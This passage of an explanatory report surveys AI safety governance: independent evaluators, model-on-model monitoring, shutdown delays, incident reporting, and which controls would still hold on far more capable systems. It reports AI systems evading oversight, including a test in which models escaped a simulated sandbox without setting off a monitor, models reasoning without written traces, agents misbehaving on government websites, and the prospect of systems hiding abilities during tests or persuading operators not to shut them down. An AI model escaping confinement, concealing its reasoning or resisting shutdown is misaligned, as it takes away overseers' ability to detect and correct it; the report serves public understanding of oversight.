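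The Decoder describes a framework Anthropic proposed earlier in 2026 that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient one. The framework would also let the authorities block risky models. Otherwise, an evaluator can only publish a warning or report it to the company's directors.

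Access also determines what evaluators can find. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model will learn little about an accident during training, while one embedded in the company can read internal warnings and ask engineers why managers overruled them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it when the findings become embarrassing.

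Qualified people are scarce too. Britain's latest budget provides another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI and defending public services against cyberattacks, and few other governments could afford that.

### Monitoring

Developers usually have one AI model monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions, and often the reasoning it writes while planning them, then raises an alarm or blocks an action that looks wrong. It can catch mistakes as well as attempts to do something unauthorized. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

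So far monitoring has been one of the more useful safeguards. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their written reasoning and computer logs. He warns that this could change, and wants developers to protect the tools that record agents' behavior as carefully as any other critical security system. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

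Monitoring a model's written reasoning becomes less useful as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. AISI tested models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without showing any working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

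AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release model without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

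*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. This matters for OpenAI's proposal, in which monitorability is supposed to set the first limit. If the trend continues, developers could reach that limit before agreeing where it is.

### Shutting a model down

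A developer can stop a model that runs on its own computers by ending the program, cancelling its passwords or cutting the network connection. A 2024 California bill would have required developers to be able to do this, and the Paris signatories have now promised it voluntarily. Shutdown works well if someone notices the problem, someone has the authority to act, and the model has not copied itself to computers the developer does not control.

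Deciding to stop a run can take longer than detecting a problem. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time.

Automatic shutdown would be faster, but false alarms give companies a reason to avoid it. If a company's agents performed a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, automatic shutdown would interrupt 1,000 harmless tasks a day. Staff who see that many false alarms tend to raise the threshold for flagging a task or ignore the warnings. Developers could reserve automatic shutdown for the most capable models and the riskiest settings, where a delay of hours in stopping a model matters more than lost work.

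### Incident reports

Incident reports let other companies and governments learn from a failure before they repeat it. A reporting system needs an agreed definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting, and somebody able to act on the reports. The best-known example is in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and those who report receive some protection from penalties in return. Regulators learn from these reports about many dangerous situations in which nobody was hurt.

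The Paris signatories similarly recognize the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as serious incidents. This is broader than California's law, which counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. Anthropic's framework would give companies 15 days to report serious security incidents. A cybersecurity bill that Britain's government is promoting would give essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack, but it covers the organizations attacked, not the developer of a model that carries out an attack.

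OpenAI's delay in revealing what its agents had done on US government websites shows why reporting deadlines are needed. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and much of what the reports contain depends on monitoring.

### What would still work on a far abler system

The proposals name superintelligence or loss of control as a danger, so their safety measures have to be judged by whether they would work on systems much more capable than the people testing them.

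| Measure | What would still work | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Showing that a system has a dangerous ability, if it displays one | Showing that it is safe, since it could recognize the test or hide what it can do |
| Independent evaluation | Checking whether the company kept its promises | Judging plans and reasoning that the evaluators cannot follow |
| Monitoring | Recording physical facts such as network traffic and electricity use | Understanding why the system acts as it does |
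| Shutdown | Cutting the power while the system is still confined | Stopping copies elsewhere, or a system that has persuaded its operators not to act |
| Incident reporting | Learning from failures of weaker models | Recovering from a first failure that is irreversible |

Measures aimed at people and equipment are the most reliable. An inspector can count chips, or check that a company waited 14 days, without being smarter than the company's model. Limits on training have the same advantage, because they apply before anyone has to control the finished system. This supports OpenAI's idea of stopping at a threshold while people can still tell what a model is doing. It also means the threshold has to come early enough to leave a margin for measurement errors.

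In a letter to Burnham dated November 29, AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Nobody yet knows, therefore, how to guarantee the first of Burnham's guardrails, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

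Researchers have studied the problem by using a weak model in place of human supervisors and a stronger model in place of superintelligence. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the error-prone answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which was much better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. The experiment did not involve a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

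Another method has two capable models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a less informed judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. That is encouraging, but the debaters could quote the story as evidence, and many questions about a superintelligence's plans would have no such text to quote.

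Developers also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI already uses auditing agents to look for misbehavior in its models. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic argued in 2024 that if adequate safeguards for far more capable systems ever exist, it will probably be because AI accelerated the research. Researchers would then have to judge work from models they do not fully trust. This is manageable in mathematics, where a simple program can check every step of a formal proof that no person could have written, but nobody has built a similar checker for the claim that a system will remain under human control.
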